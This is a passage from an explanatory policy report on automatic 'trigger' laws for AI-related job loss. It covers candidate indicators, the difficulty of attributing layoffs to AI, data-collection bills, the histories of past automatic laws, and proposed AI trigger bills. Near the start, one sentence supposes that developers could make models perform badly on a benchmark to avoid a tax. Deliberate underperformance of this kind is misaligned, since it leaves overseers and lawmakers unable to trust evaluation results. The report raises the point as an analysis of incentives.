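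Tests also become less useful over time. The *AI Workforce PREPARE Act* (2025), a Senate bill to improve data on AI and jobs, would fund prizes for better tests designed to avoid two common faults. The questions may have been in a model's training data, which is hard to detect, and a test that is too easy soon stops distinguishing between good models. A trigger would add a third problem, because developers would have a reason to make their models do badly on the test if a high score brought in a new tax.

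Token sales have a different weakness. A token is a short piece of text, often part of a word, and AI companies usually charge by the token. If the price halves and customers use twice as many, revenue stays the same even though AI is doing more. Counting tokens instead would not help much, since an agent that retries a job ten times uses far more tokens without replacing any more workers. Neither figure shows whether a person still checks the result, which under the threshold argument determines when the jobs go.

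Hiring in exposed occupations is closer to the harm, and most of the evidence of an effect so far has appeared there. But its link to AI depends on statistical choices. For example, adjusting for education cut the gap that Brynjolfsson and colleagues found among young workers from 18 points to 9. A 10-point trigger would have been met without that adjustment but not with it, so the law would have to specify the method in advance.

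Revisions cause problems for any trigger based on job counts. In December 2026 the Bureau of Labor Statistics cut its estimates for September and October by 78,000 jobs, according to PBS News' *U.S. hiring stalls as employers cut 6,000 jobs in November* (2026). Published unemployment rates change much less because the bureau revises them only once a year, when it updates its seasonal adjustments, as Sahm explains. This is a large part of the unemployment rate's appeal to lawmakers, despite what it misses.

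Labour's share of income, the part of national income that workers receive in pay and benefits, can fall even while everyone keeps a job. It is too slow and too often revised to trigger emergency payments. But it may be the most relevant figure in the table for triggering a permanent tax on capital or long-term income support, where a year's delay matters less.

#### Using two indicators

A law can also combine indicators. Suppose each of two indicators misses 30% of shocks and gives a false alarm in 10% of calm years, and their errors are independent. If either can set off the law, it misses a shock only when both fail:

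*0.3 × 0.3 = 9%*

If either statistic can trigger the law, there is a false alarm in 19% of calm years. If the law requires both, false alarms fall to 1%, but it misses 51% of shocks, about as many as the poor trigger in the earlier example. Legislators who add a second condition to reassure sceptics could therefore badly weaken the law without noticing. In practice, two statistics from the same labour market tend to be wrong at the same time, so adding a second changes both error rates by less than this under either rule.

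### Whether AI caused a layoff

A trigger could avoid this inference by counting the people who lose their jobs to AI, but someone would then have to establish the cause of each layoff, and even an honest employer may be unable to do that.

Suppose an insurer has 100 people who each handle ten claims a day. AI lets each of them handle 12.5. In the same year the insurer loses a fifth of its customers, so claims fall from 1,000 a day to 800. It now needs only 64 people and lays off 36. Without AI, the loss of customers would have eliminated 20 jobs, which leaves 16 for AI. But if the insurer had kept its customers, AI would have eliminated 20 jobs, which leaves 16 for the lost business. AI accounts for either 44% or 56% of the layoffs, depending on which cause is counted first, and either order is valid.

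Other employers may answer truthfully and still leave out job losses caused by AI. A translation agency that has never used AI may dismiss staff because its clients have started using it. A firm that stops hiring juniors has no layoff to explain. A company that reorganises slowly may find it hard to trace a dismissal to software it bought years earlier.

#### New York's checkbox

New York has tried asking employers about AI-related layoffs. The federal Worker Adjustment and Retraining Notification (WARN) Act requires employers with at least 100 employees to give 60 days' notice of a layoff of 50 or more people at one site, as SHRM's *New York State Requires Employers to Disclose AI-Related Layoffs* (2025) explains. New York's version covers employers with 50 or more employees, can apply to layoffs of as few as 25, and requires 90 days' notice.

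In March 2025, New York added a question to its layoff notice form. Employers tick a box if "technological innovation or automation" contributed to the layoffs, then specify on a second screen whether the technology was AI or something else, according to TheWrap's *New York Becomes First State*. About a year later, the National Law Review found that more than 160 companies had filed notices and none had ticked the box. In December 2026, *These states require companies to admit AI is taking your job* (Giella, 2026) still reported no notices that cited AI.

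Companies' public statements give a very different impression. The outplacement firm Challenger, Gray & Christmas tracks announced job cuts and the reasons employers give for them. By its count, which Giella cites, employers attributed 142,393 cuts to AI in the first 11 months of 2026, or 21% of the total, compared with 54,694 in the same period of 2025. The employers that gave AI as a reason in November included insurers and makers of consumer products as well as technology companies.

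The two counts cover different places and different layoffs, so they need not match. Companies also have different incentives when they speak to investors and when they fill in a government form. An executive who tells investors that AI has made staff unnecessary sounds efficient, even if the real reason is weak sales. On a government form, the same admission brings no benefit and may damage the company's reputation, a risk that Briefly's *No Company Has Admitted to Replacing Workers With AI in New York* mentions. The announcements may overstate AI's role, and the forms may understate it. The employment lawyer Michael Goldfarb told Giella that without clear guidance on what counts and whether an answer is mandatory, "a checkbox is only going to be a checkbox".

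New York's result shows that a trigger tied to the box would not have fired, and probably would not have fired in a real wave of displacement either. AI may still have caused layoffs in the state.

### Requiring proof or ignoring the cause

Lawmakers can make AI's role in job losses a condition for triggering a law, a condition for receiving payments, or neither. New Jersey's proposed AI Workforce Transition Act makes it a condition for payments. The act would give 26 extra weeks of unemployment benefits to people displaced by AI, according to MultiState's *AI Workforce Protection Bills Emerge as States Weigh Job Displacement Risks*. CBS News' *As AI layoff fears mount, lawmakers weigh a bigger safety net* reports that a bill Senator Ron Wyden introduced in October 2026 would double the duration of unemployment benefits to 52 weeks if the jobless rate jumps, whatever the cause.

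The main argument for requiring workers to prove that AI caused their job loss is that it saves money. Suppose a million people lose their jobs in a downturn, 300,000 of them because of AI, and the benefit is $10,000 each. Paying everyone costs $10 billion. If the law requires proof and only a fifth of the 300,000 can supply it, the cost is $600 million. Of the $9.4 billion saved, $7 billion would have gone to people who lost their jobs for other reasons. The other $2.4 billion would have gone to the 240,000 people who lost their jobs because of AI but couldn't prove it. Trade Adjustment Assistance, which required workers to prove that imports had caused their job loss, also failed to reach many of the people it was meant to help.

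Requiring proof that AI caused a layoff also gives employers a reason to hide the cause. The New Jersey bill would require 90 days' notice for layoffs caused by AI, with penalties of up to $3,000 per worker. A Minnesota bill would entitle workers displaced by AI to 90 days of continued employment on full wages. Both might help workers whose employers are candid. But the bills would make it expensive to admit that AI caused a layoff, and New York's employers would not tick a box admitting this even when it cost them nothing.

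A trigger law that ignores the cause of job losses will also take effect in ordinary recessions. This is less wasteful than it sounds, because people who lose their jobs in a recession also need money. Choosing the remedy is a larger problem, because a legislature cannot tell from a single unemployment figure whether the old jobs will come back, in which case temporary benefits would be enough.

A compromise would be to look for AI's effect in national statistics instead of in individual cases. For example, a law could start longer benefits when unemployment in the most exposed quarter of occupations has risen two percentage points more than in the unexposed ones. That is about twice the smallest difference that Massenkoff and McCrory could detect in a similar comparison. Once the benefits were triggered, anyone who had lost a job could claim them, and no employer would have to admit that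 AI was the reason. Congress would still have to agree in advance on which occupations count as exposed, and a slump in office work that AI didn't cause could also trigger the benefits.

This seems the best use of evidence about AI, with a general indicator such as the Sahm rule starting basic benefits in any fast shock. This approach requires better statistics on occupations than the government now publishes.

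### Bills to collect better data

Most of the early federal bills on AI and jobs are meant to fill that gap. GovAI's *How Congress Is Approaching AI’s Labor Market Impacts* reviews six introduced between March 2025 and March 2026: the AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act, the AI Workforce PREPARE Act, the Workforce of the Future Act, the AI Workforce Training Act, the Investing in Tomorrow's Workforce Act and the Economy of the Future Commission Act. GovAI finds two main priorities, measuring AI's effects and supporting training. The AI Workforce Training Act, for instance, would give employers a tax credit for 30% of what they spend on AI training, up to $2,500 per employee, according to American Action Forum's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Policy Tracker*.

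GovAI doubts that anyone can reliably attribute layoffs to AI or identify the workers likely to be displaced. It also questions whether pilots, grants and tax credits could grow quickly enough if AI's effects came faster than those of earlier technological shifts. It would like Congress to fill gaps with measures such as stronger unemployment insurance and policies that can expand with AI's effects, as a trigger law is meant to do.

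The table gives the latest known status of the main bills and laws on data.

| Measure | What it would collect | Status |
|---|---|---|
| AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act (federal) | Quarterly counts of layoffs, hires, unfilled jobs and retraining due to AI | Introduced in the Senate in November 2025 and the House in June 2026 |
| AI Workforce PREPARE Act (federal) | Survey data, forecasts and AI's role in mass layoffs | Introduced in December 2025; Senate hearing in July 2026 |
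| Workforce Transparency Act (federal) | Voluntary data on how people use AI | Introduced in the Senate in 2026 |
| AI Labor Information Act (New York) | Annual employer reports on AI's effect on hiring | Passed in June 2026; unsigned in early September |
| SB 951 (California) | AI's role in mass layoffs, with quarterly state summaries | Signed in September 2026; takes effect in July 2027 |
| Public Act 26-15 (Connecticut) | AI's role in layoffs that require notice | In effect since October 2026 |
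| Bills in New Jersey, Pennsylvania, Illinois and Minnesota | AI's role in layoffs that require notice | Under consideration in August 2026 |

The federal bills will lapse when the current Congress ends in early January 2027, unless it passes them in its last weeks. Members of the next Congress, which Democrats will control, would have to reintroduce them. Several of the bills have sponsors from both parties, so the change in control may not affect their chances much.

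#### The Clarity Act

The *AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act* (2025), from the Republican Josh Hawley and the Democrat Mark Warner, would require listed companies and federal agencies to report AI-related job impacts to the Labor Department every quarter. The department would decide which private companies also have to report. Reports would be due within 30 days of the quarter's end, and the department would publish the results within 60 days of it. Someone laid off in early January might not appear in a published report until the end of May.

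The bill covers layoffs "substantially due" to AI but does not define the phrase, and it sets no penalty for failing to report a layoff. Its most useful feature may be the count of jobs that a company has decided not to refill because of AI, since layoff notices do not show slow hiring. But the count includes only positions that somebody held in the previous quarter, so a firm that used to create 50 new junior positions every year and now creates none would have nothing to report.

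#### The PREPARE Act

The PREPARE Act relies less on employers' explanations. It would add questions to existing government surveys about how intensively people use AI and how it changes the time their work takes. Depending on the wording, the answers could show whether people are spending less time checking AI's output, which is the best early sign of a late jump in job loss. The bill would also have the Census Bureau track moves between at least 15 occupations and let the Labor Department hire up to 20 technical experts. It would authorise $53.5 million in total, according to the American Action Forum.

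For mass layoffs, the bill would make employers state whether AI was a "substantial factor" and estimate the percentage of job losses due to it. A good-faith estimate is enough, so the insurer in the earlier example could write either 44% or 56%. Labor Department guidance might set one method, which would at least make the answers comparable. Carol Rogers of the Indiana Business Research Center asked for standard definitions for this reason at the July hearing described in Roll Call's *Lawmakers want better data on AI’s workforce impacts* (2026).

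The economist Liya Palagashvili suggested at the same hearing that employers add each worker's occupation to the wage records they already report. Officials could then see which occupations were growing or shrinking without asking anyone why. These records might be more useful for a trigger law than any layoff disclosure, because they cover hiring as well as dismissals.

The PREPARE Act would also require yearly forecasts of employment in at least 15 occupations two, four and eight years ahead, and officials would score them against actual employment. The forecasts would exclude the effects of unrelated shocks, including recessions, which makes the forecasters easier to judge. But if American firms tend to act on new technology during downturns, the forecasts would omit the circumstances in which job losses are most likely to be sudden.

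None of these data would arrive quickly. If the next Congress passed the PREPARE Act in January 2027, agencies would have until January 2028 to revise their surveys, and employers would start reporting AI's role in layoffs at about the same time. The first figures on moves between occupations would be due by July 2028. A trigger law passed before then would have to start with the unemployment rate or another existing statistic, but it could name the better indicator that would later replace it.

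## How automatic laws have performed

The United States already has a trigger law based on unemployment. Extended Benefits, created in 1970, is supposed to lengthen unemployment insurance without a new vote in any state where unemployment is high. Congress has used similar rules to cut deficits and doctors' fees. Switzerland has used one to tax carbon, and the World Bank has used one to insure poor countries against epidemics.

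Such a law can fail because its trigger doesn't fire, because its measures arrive late, or because of an **override**, a later vote that suspends, weakens or repeals the law when it is about to take effect. Overrides are always possible, since no legislature can bind its successors. Suppose a law has an 80% chance of getting past each of these dangers, independently of the others. Its chance of working is then

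*0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 ≈ 51%*

so a law that looks fairly sound at every stage does about as well as the trigger in the earlier example that missed half of all shocks.

### Extended Benefits

Most states pay unemployment insurance for up to 26 weeks. Extended Benefits adds 13 or 20 weeks when a state meets one of several tests. Some tests use the insured unemployment rate, which is the share of workers covered by the insurance who are drawing regular benefits. Other tests use the total unemployment rate, which comes from the government's household survey.

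| Test | States using it in early 2021 | Level required | Comparison with earlier years | Extra weeks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insured rate | All | 5% over 13 weeks | At least 120% of the average for the same weeks of the previous two years | 13 |
| Insured rate, optional | 37 | 6% over 13 weeks | None | 13 |
| Total rate, optional | About half | 6.5% over three months | At least 110% of the rate in the same months of either previous year | 13 |
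| Total rate, higher level | The same half | 8% over three months | As above | 20 |

Extended Benefits started late in the recession that began in December 2007. The insured unemployment rate seldom reaches 5%, and few states had adopted the optional tests based on total unemployment, partly because states normally pay half the cost of the extra weeks. Without waiting for the triggers, Congress created a separate emergency programme in June 2008, which lasted until the end of 2013. In February 2009 it also offered to pay the full cost of Extended Benefits for a time, and many states then adopted the optional tests. California's extra weeks began on 28 March 2009, when unemployment there was already 9.7%.

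Nearly 100,000 Californians lost their extra weeks of unemployment benefits in May 2012, when the state's unemployment rate was 10.9%. Bell, Hedin and colleagues (2021) explain in *Why Extended UI Benefits were Turned Off Prematurely for Workers* that unemployment had been high for so long that California no longer passed the comparison with earlier years. The current rate had to be at least 110% of the rate in an earlier year, and Congress had temporarily let states look back three years instead of two. To qualify at 10.9%, California needed a rate of 9.9% or less in one of those three years, but the rate had been higher in all of them.

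#### Minnesota in 2020

In 2020 the trigger took effect quickly. Minnesota's extra weeks became available on 3 May, less than two months after the pandemic layoffs began, and every state except South Dakota activated the programme that year. This was early enough because most people still had months of regular benefits left.

The programme then shut off automatically, because in the early 1980s Congress had stopped counting people on extended benefits in the insured rate. Suppose 6,000 of a state's 100,000 covered workers draw regular benefits, so the insured rate is 6%. After six months, 2,000 of them are still out of work and move to extended benefits, while the number on regular benefits falls to 4,000. The insured rate is now 4%, so extended benefits stop, although 6,000 people are still drawing benefits.

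This is roughly what happened in Minnesota, where the official rate had fallen to 4.80% by December 2020 and Extended Benefits ended that month. Bell and colleagues calculate that the rate would have been 7.41%, and rising, if it had included people on extensions. More than 25,000 Minnesotans were drawing Extended Benefits in the last week. By late March 2021 the same flaw had ended the programme early in 32 states and territories, where at least 314,841 people had used it. Many of them could move to a federal emergency programme that Congress had just lengthened, so fewer than that were left without benefits.

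Arizona's extra weeks of unemployment benefits ended on 12 December 2020, when its total unemployment rate was 7.4%, according to the U.S. Department of Labor's *Trigger Notice No. 2020* (2020). That rate was high enough to pass the 6.5% test, but Arizona had not adopted it. Bell and colleagues report that several states have adopted and repealed the test more than once as federal funding for it started and stopped.

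#### Permanent job loss

The comparison with earlier years would be a serious flaw if AI displaced people permanently. Suppose a state's insured rate jumps from 2% to 5.5% and stays there. The rate is 275% of the average of the previous two years in the first year, 147% in the second, and 100% in the third. The extra weeks of benefits then end, though as many people are out of work as when the extra weeks began. The Sahm rule has a similar weakness.

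The insured rate also depends on how many people claim. If one unemployed person in three draws regular benefits, total unemployment must reach about 15% before the insured rate reaches 5%. The Washington Center for Equitable Growth's *Why Unemployment Insurance Alone Is Not Enough in the AI Era* cites official figures from 2022 showing that almost three-quarters of potentially eligible unemployed people did not apply. It calls the programme's role in past recessions "exceedingly limited" and counts nine times that Congress has passed temporary extensions instead.

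Those emergency laws have often been generous, but Congress usually sets their expiry dates before anyone knows how long the slump will last. The 2008 programme lapsed five times while Congress argued over renewing it.

### Paying the money in 2020

In March 2020 Congress moved about as fast as it ever does. Within two weeks of the first shutdowns it had added $600 a week to unemployment benefits, extended them by 13 weeks and covered freelancers, who normally get nothing. The states were responsible for paying out the benefits. New claims rose from below 300,000 a week to around 6 million within three weeks.

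Many state systems ran on decades-old software. Congress chose a flat $600 largely because states could not reprogram their computers quickly enough to pay each worker a percentage of lost wages, so most recipients got more than they had earned at work. The Labor Department's inspector general later found that states took an average of 25 days from the law's passage to begin paying the supplement, 38 to begin paying freelancers and 50 to begin paying the extra weeks. These averages cover only the first payment in each state, and some people waited far longer.

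States also paid criminals. Freelancers could at first report their earnings without proof, because that was the only way to pay them quickly, and gangs applied with stolen identities. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal spending for Congress, estimated the fraud at $100 billion to $135 billion, or 11% to 15% of all unemployment benefits paid during the emergency.

Even a short gap in the law could stop payments for months. The emergency programmes lapsed in late December 2020, and Congress renewed them within days. But about 185,000 Californians whose benefits had run out in the meantime could not claim again until March, according to Bell and colleagues, because the state needed that long to update its system.

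A trigger would have removed the debate in Congress, which was the shortest part of the delay in March 2020, but not the wait for software. A law that takes effect on the right day but then needs 50 days of programming is slower than an ordinary law passed in two weeks and run by an agency that is ready. The main advantage of legislating in advance may therefore be that states can write and test the software, and decide how to check identities, before millions of people apply at once.

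### Deficit targets and spending limits

Congress has also used automatic rules to force itself to do unpopular things. The best-known example is the Gramm-Rudman-Hollings Act of December 1985. It set yearly limits on the federal deficit that fell from $171.9 billion in 1986 to zero in 1991. If forecasts made in August showed a deficit well above the limit, the president had to make across-the-board spending cuts, half from defence and half from other programmes. Social Security, food stamps and many other programmes were exempt.

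The cuts were mainly a threat. One of the act's authors later said its purpose was to make Congress and the president compromise, according to *Statutory Budget Controls in Effect Between 1985 and 2002* (2011), a report by Congress's own research staff, the Congressional Research Service. In July 1986 the Supreme Court struck down the trigger because it let the head of an agency that answers to Congress tell the president what to cut. When Congress repaired the act in 1987, it gave that job to the president's budget office. It also raised the deficit limit for 1988 from $108 billion to $144 billion and postponed the deadline for a balanced budget to 1993.

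The trigger fired for three of the five years from 1986 to 1990. Keith (2004) reports in *Budget Sequesters* that the $11.7 billion of cuts for 1986 took full effect, that the $20 billion of cuts for 1988 lasted two months before a budget deal replaced them, and that Congress reduced the cuts for 1990 from $16.1 billion to about $4.6 billion. The actual deficit in these three years averaged about $60 billion over the limit.

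One reason was that the act's indicator was a deficit forecast made on a single date. The government could pass the test by selling an asset or moving a payment into another year, and nothing happened if the actual deficit turned out larger than forecast.

In 1990 Congress replaced the limits with a different kind of rule. It first agreed on a package of tax increases and spending cuts, then required later laws on taxes and benefits to pay for themselves. If they didn't, automatic cuts would follow. No such cuts ever took place. The budget was in surplus by 1998, though much of the improvement came from a booming economy. Congress then began to pass special laws to avoid the rules, and in December 2002 it canceled the cuts that were due over the next four years.

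The 1990 rules protected an agreement that already existed, whereas the 1985 rules were supposed to produce one. A trigger law for AI job loss would resemble the more successful 1990 rules if it started a benefit whose size and rules Congress had already settled. A law that ordered a future Congress to find a remedy once unemployment passed 7% would resemble the 1985 rules.

#### The Budget Control Act

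Congress tried to force a bargain again in August 2011. The Budget Control Act capped the spending that Congress approves each year and required a bipartisan committee to propose at least $1.5 trillion of further savings over a decade. If Congress did not enact at least $1.2 trillion of savings from the committee's proposals, lower caps and automatic cuts would follow in January 2013. The committee never produced a bill.

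Congress delayed the cuts by two months and reduced them by $24 billion. It then raised the caps in 2013, 2015, 2018 and 2019, each time for two years, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Budget Control Act* (2019). The 2019 law added $168 billion for 2020 alone. Nearly $2 trillion of spending over the decade was also exempt from the caps, most of it for wars and emergencies. The caps expired in 2021.

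Yet the caps probably did restrain spending. The Congressional Research Service's *Were the Discretionary Spending Caps Effective?* (2023) compares actual spending with a projection made before the act, and finds that actual spending was lower in every year from 2012 to 2019. Each time Congress overrode the caps, it had to negotiate up from the lower figure they set. An override therefore doesn't prove that an automatic law had no effect.

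The act also cut benefits and other programmes that run without yearly approval, and this part has worked much better. Congress planned these cuts for 2013 to 2021 but has since extended them to 2032, and into 2033 for Medicare, the public health insurance for older people, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Annual Mandatory Spending Sequester Through FY2033*. The 2027 cuts total $38.2 billion, of which $27.4 billion is a 2% cut in Medicare and some smaller health programmes, as the Congressional Research Service's *The FY2027 Mandatory Spending Sequester* (2026) shows. But Congress suspended the Medicare cut for almost two years during the pandemic.

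These cuts survived because later majorities found them useful. When Congress raised the caps, it could extend the cuts by a year or two and count the distant savings against the new spending.

### Two rules for Medicare

In 1997 Congress adopted a formula to control what Medicare paid doctors. The annual target for spending on their services grew roughly in line with the economy. If spending exceeded the target, the formula would cut the fee for every service until Medicare had recovered the excess. A doctor who saw fewer patients to help meet the target would have lost income and hardly changed the total, so no doctor had a reason to do it.

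Medicare's Sustainable Growth Rate formula cut physician fees by 4.8% in 2002, the only cut it ever made. The Congressional Research Service's *The Sustainable Growth Rate (SGR) and Medicare Physician Payments* (2015) lists 17 laws that Congress passed from 2003 to April 2014 to override the formula. Some overrides lasted a year or more, and two lasted a month. In 2010 Congress missed its own deadline three times and had to restore the fees afterwards.

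Each override made the next cut larger, because Congress usually postponed the reduction without cancelling it. Suppose the formula requires fees to fall by 5% a year and Congress freezes them for four years. In the fifth year the fees have to drop all at once to where five cuts would have left them:

*1 − 0.95⁵ ≈ 23%*

The actual cut to Medicare's payments to doctors, scheduled for January 2012, was 27.4%. Congress was certain to override it again, because no member wanted to explain to patients why their doctor had stopped taking Medicare.

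Repeal was also hard, because official forecasts are based on existing law. They included cuts that nobody expected to happen, so abolishing the formula counted as new spending. The estimated cost of freezing fees for ten years fell from $273 billion in July 2012 to $138 billion by February 2013, because spending on doctors had slowed. Congress repealed the formula in April 2015, just before a 21% cut in fees. Medical associations had campaigned for repeal for more than a decade, according to *SGR Repealed In Historic Bipartisan Agreement* (2015).

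The formula was of some use. Most of the overrides froze fees, and none raised them by more than 2.2% a year, so doctors may have settled for less than they would have demanded without the threat. But this restraint came with an emergency every year or so.

Medicare's other rule requires much less and has achieved less. A 2003 law requires the programme's trustees to issue a funding warning if two annual reports in a row project that general taxes will pay for more than 45% of Medicare within seven years. The president must then propose a remedy, and Congress must consider it quickly but does not have to pass anything.

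The trustees issued warnings every year from 2007 to 2013, and have done so again every year since 2018. The June 2026 warning was the ninth in a row, according to AARP (2026), an association for older Americans, and the sixteenth overall. The Congressional Research Service's *Medicare Trigger* (2022) found that only one had led to a proposal, from George W. Bush in February 2008. The House responded by suspending its fast procedure, and did so again in 2009. Presidents of both parties have treated the duty to propose a law as advisory, because the Constitution lets them decide what to recommend. The indicator has worked as designed for almost twenty years, but Congress has never passed a law in response to a warning.

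### Switzerland's carbon levy

Switzerland has taxed the carbon dioxide from heating oil and natural gas since 2008. The government publishes emission targets in advance, along with how much the tax will rise if the country misses them. For example, the rate for 2018 depended on emissions from these fuels in 2016. If they were above 73% of their 1990 level, the tax would rise to 96 francs a tonne, and if they were above 76%, to 120 francs. Emissions were between the two thresholds, so the tax rose to 96 francs.

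| From January | Francs per tonne of CO₂ |
|---|---|
| 2008 | 12 |
| 2010 | 36 |
| 2014 | 60 |
| 2016 | 84 |
| 2018 | 96 |
| 2022 | 120 |

The levy did not rise in 2009, because emissions had met that year's target. It has still gone up tenfold in 14 years, without a separate vote on any of the increases.

The levy's design avoids several of the problems that ruined the American rules. Each missed target triggers one limited increase, so misses don't build up into a sudden, large one. About two-thirds of the revenue goes back to residents and businesses, and each resident gets an equal amount, deducted from their health insurance bill. The levy also excludes petrol and diesel, and drivers might have fought it harder than tenants do. It has now reached its legal maximum, so it can't rise automatically again unless parliament raises the ceiling.

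In June 2021, 51.6% of Swiss voters rejected a new climate law that would have allowed a levy of up to 210 francs. Six months later the levy still rose to 120 francs, because the old law remained in force and emissions had missed the 2020 target. Opponents would have had to start a new campaign to stop this increase, because it was already in the law.

### The World Bank's pandemic bonds

After the Ebola epidemic of 2014, the World Bank wanted money to reach poor countries as soon as an outbreak began to spread. In 2017 it sold $320 million of bonds and arranged another $105 million of similar cover. Investors received high interest, and Japan and Germany paid most of it. If an epidemic met certain conditions, the investors would lose some or all of their money, which would go to the affected countries.

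The conditions for a coronavirus payout included at least 250 deaths in developing countries, at least 20 deaths in a second country, and a case count still growing at a statistically significant rate. Nothing could be paid until 12 weeks after the outbreak began. COVID-19 met the conditions on deaths in February 2020, and the 12 weeks ended in late March. The firm that checked the data confirmed growth only on 17 April, when there were more than 2 million confirmed cases worldwide. The bonds then released about $196 million for 64 countries.

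An earlier Ebola outbreak in the Democratic Republic of the Congo, which began in 2018, killed more than 2,200 people. The bonds paid out nothing because almost all of the deaths were in one country.

Each condition had a purpose. Investors would have demanded even more interest if a small outbreak could cost them their money, and the rule that an outbreak must still be growing kept the bonds from paying for an epidemic that was already ending. But the bonds paid only if every condition held, which made them more likely to fail to pay when they should. The contracts also could not be overridden, so nobody could vote to withhold the money from the countries or to release it sooner. The bonds expired in July 2020, and the World Bank dropped its plan for a second issue.

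### Whether payments outlast cuts

One might expect a rule that pays people to last longer than one that cuts their income or taxes them. The table compares the cases.

| Rule | Effect | Did it act on time? | Later votes | Fate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extended Benefits, 1970 | Pays | Late in 2008–09; fast in 2020, then stopped too soon | Narrowed in the early 1980s | In force |
| Gramm-Rudman-Hollings, 1985 | Cuts | Cuts for three years of five | Limits eased once, cuts undone or reduced twice | Replaced in 1990 |
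| Medicare doctors' fees, 1997 | Cuts | One cut, in 2002 | 17 overrides | Repealed in 2015 |
| Medicare funding warning, 2003 | Calls for a proposal | 16 warnings | House suspended its procedure twice | In force, without result |
| Budget Control Act caps, 2011 | Cuts | Lower caps delayed two months | Raised by four laws | Expired in 2021 |
| Budget Control Act benefit cuts, 2011 | Cuts | Delayed two months | Medicare cut suspended in the pandemic; all extended repeatedly | In force to 2032 |
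| Swiss levy, 2008 | Taxes | Five increases | No increase cancelled | In force, at its maximum |
| Pandemic bonds, 2017 | Pays | Over three months into the pandemic | None possible | Not renewed in 2020 |

The best support for the idea is Social Security, which is not in the table. Its pensions have risen automatically with prices since 1975. The increases cost far more than anything above, but Congress has seriously interfered with them only once, when it delayed the 1983 increase by six months. By contrast, three of the four American rules that cut spending were gone within 18 years, two of them within ten.

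However, the Swiss levy and the benefit cuts of 2011 have lasted, and both moved in small steps. A 2% cut is easier to bear than a 27% cut. Size does not explain everything, since the first cut in doctors' fees that Congress stopped, in 2003, was only about 4%. The doctors were one profession with a shared complaint, while the 2% cut applied to hospitals, doctors and insurers alike and helped Congress pay for other things.

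Rules that pay out money may also be less durable than they look. Congress kept Extended Benefits but changed how officials count the unemployed, a technical amendment that few voters are likely to have noticed. One scholar whom Bell and colleagues cite thought the changes of those years "very nearly disabled the program". Eight hand-picked cases, mostly from one country, can't establish a general pattern in politics, but they suggest a risk for a trigger law that starts a benefit and a tax together. A later Congress might well keep the benefit and cancel the tax, and the law would then add to the deficit every year.

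### What helps a law survive

Setting money aside makes legislators less tempted to cancel an automatic payment, because doing so would free little money for other uses. American employers pay a tax into state unemployment funds in good years for this reason. The protection depends on the size of the fund. Many states emptied theirs in the recession of 2007 to 2009 and had to borrow, and some then cut benefits. Florida now pays benefits for at most 12 weeks. A fund for AI job loss would have to grow through calm years when it seemed unnecessary, and legislators would be tempted to spend it.

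Benefits are much easier to protect when the people who receive them are organised. Doctors defeated a formula 17 times because they had associations in every state and patients who would complain. People displaced by AI will be spread across many occupations, and nobody knows who they are before the trigger fires, so they would be safer in a programme that other people also rely on. The Economic Policy Institute's *A pro-worker AI policy playbook* warns that a separate unemployment programme for AI could have trouble winning renewal from Congress, which let Trade Adjustment Assistance expire.

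The Swiss case shows that small steps are easier to defend, but they suit a tax better than a benefit, because someone who loses a job needs most of the money at once. A legislature could still use one of Skladany's sliding scales to keep the law's total cost from jumping.

Automatic laws also depend on their default, meaning what happens if Congress does nothing. The 2011 cuts go ahead unless both chambers and the president agree to stop them, whereas a Medicare funding warning has no effect unless they agree to act. A trigger law should therefore start payments automatically, with funding already in place. A law that needs a later vote on funding is closer to a Medicare funding warning than to a benefit. A strong default could not save the doctors' formula, though, because almost nobody in Congress wanted its cuts.

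### The democratic objection

An automatic law lets one legislature decide what will happen under a later one. In 1789 Thomas Jefferson wrote to James Madison that the earth belongs to the living, and that every law ought to lapse after 19 years so that no generation could govern the next. A trigger law for AI is more open to this objection than most, because legislators know so little about the conditions in which it will take effect. In 2027 they might set a threshold, a benefit and a list of exposed occupations that all turn out to be badly chosen by 2035.

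Defenders of automatic laws usually point out that a later legislature can repeal them. Congress overrode the formula for doctors' pay whenever it wanted to, and it rewrote the deficit limits within two years. On this evidence, automatic laws bind later majorities too weakly to threaten democracy much.

The reply is incomplete. Repeal in the United States can require 60 senators and the president, so a minority may be able to keep a law that most members would no longer pass. The Swiss levy rose half a year after voters rejected a stronger version. They had not voted to abolish the existing law, but some must have thought they had voted against higher heating bills.

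However, the same is true of ordinary laws and of having no law. If Congress leaves unemployment insurance alone, workers who lose their jobs in 2035 will live under rules whose main features date from 1935 and 1970, and a minority of senators will be able to block changes to those rules too. Madison answered Jefferson partly along these lines, arguing that laws that kept expiring would leave people unsure of their rights and that the living also benefit from what earlier generations set up.

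A trigger law can partly meet the objection with an expiry date that makes a new majority reconsider it every eight or ten years. But the emergency benefits of 2008 and 2020 lapsed while millions of people depended on them, because their expiry dates took no account of unemployment. A law could instead expire only in a year when its trigger has not fired. Later majorities could then drop it in calm times, and payments would not stop in the middle of a shock.

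## Trigger bills and proposals for AI job loss

Congress has not passed a trigger law for AI job loss, but in 2026 several members drafted or planned one, and a congressional candidate and two AI companies proposed their own. Most of the proposals use the unemployment rate as the indicator. They differ on how high it must go to trigger action and on what that action should be. The table lists them alongside a bill that has no trigger.

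| Proposal | Condition | Response | Who pays | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Tax and Work Protection Act (Casar) | Unemployment, including discouraged workers, above 5% | Higher tax on AI and more money for public jobs | AI companies | In House committees |
| Schatz's plan | Unemployment above 5.5% for two quarters | Federal agencies give priority to employment | Existing programmes | Announced as a plan in February |
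| Stability and Opportunity for Workers Act (Wyden) | Unemployment of 8.5% for the longest benefits | Up to 52 weeks of benefits | Federal government | Draft published in October |
| AI Dividend (Bores) | Large-scale displacement by AI | Cash payments | A share of AI's gains | Campaign proposal |
| Anthropic's framework | Three tiers, one at 10% unemployment | Stronger measures in worse conditions | Depends on the tier | Company proposal |
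| OpenAI's adaptive safety nets | Labour market measures, without numbers | Temporary benefits and cash | Left open | Company proposal |
| Make AI Work for Americans Act (Kelly) | None | Standing fund for workers | Large technology companies | Introduced in September |

### A tax that rises with unemployment

Representative Greg Casar of Texas and two other Democrats introduced the AI Tax and Work Protection Act, H.R. 10044, on 6 August 2026. The House referred it to the Committee on Education and Workforce and the Committee on Ways and Means (U.S. Congress, *AI Tax and Work Protection Act*, 2026). The bill would tax AI companies at a rate that depends on unemployment and spend the money on creating jobs.

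According to PRIA's *AI Tax and Work Protection Act*, a summary written for households, companies that develop large AI models or sell access to them would pay whichever of these is larger each year:

*2% × market value of the tokens processed*

*3% × revenue from AI services*

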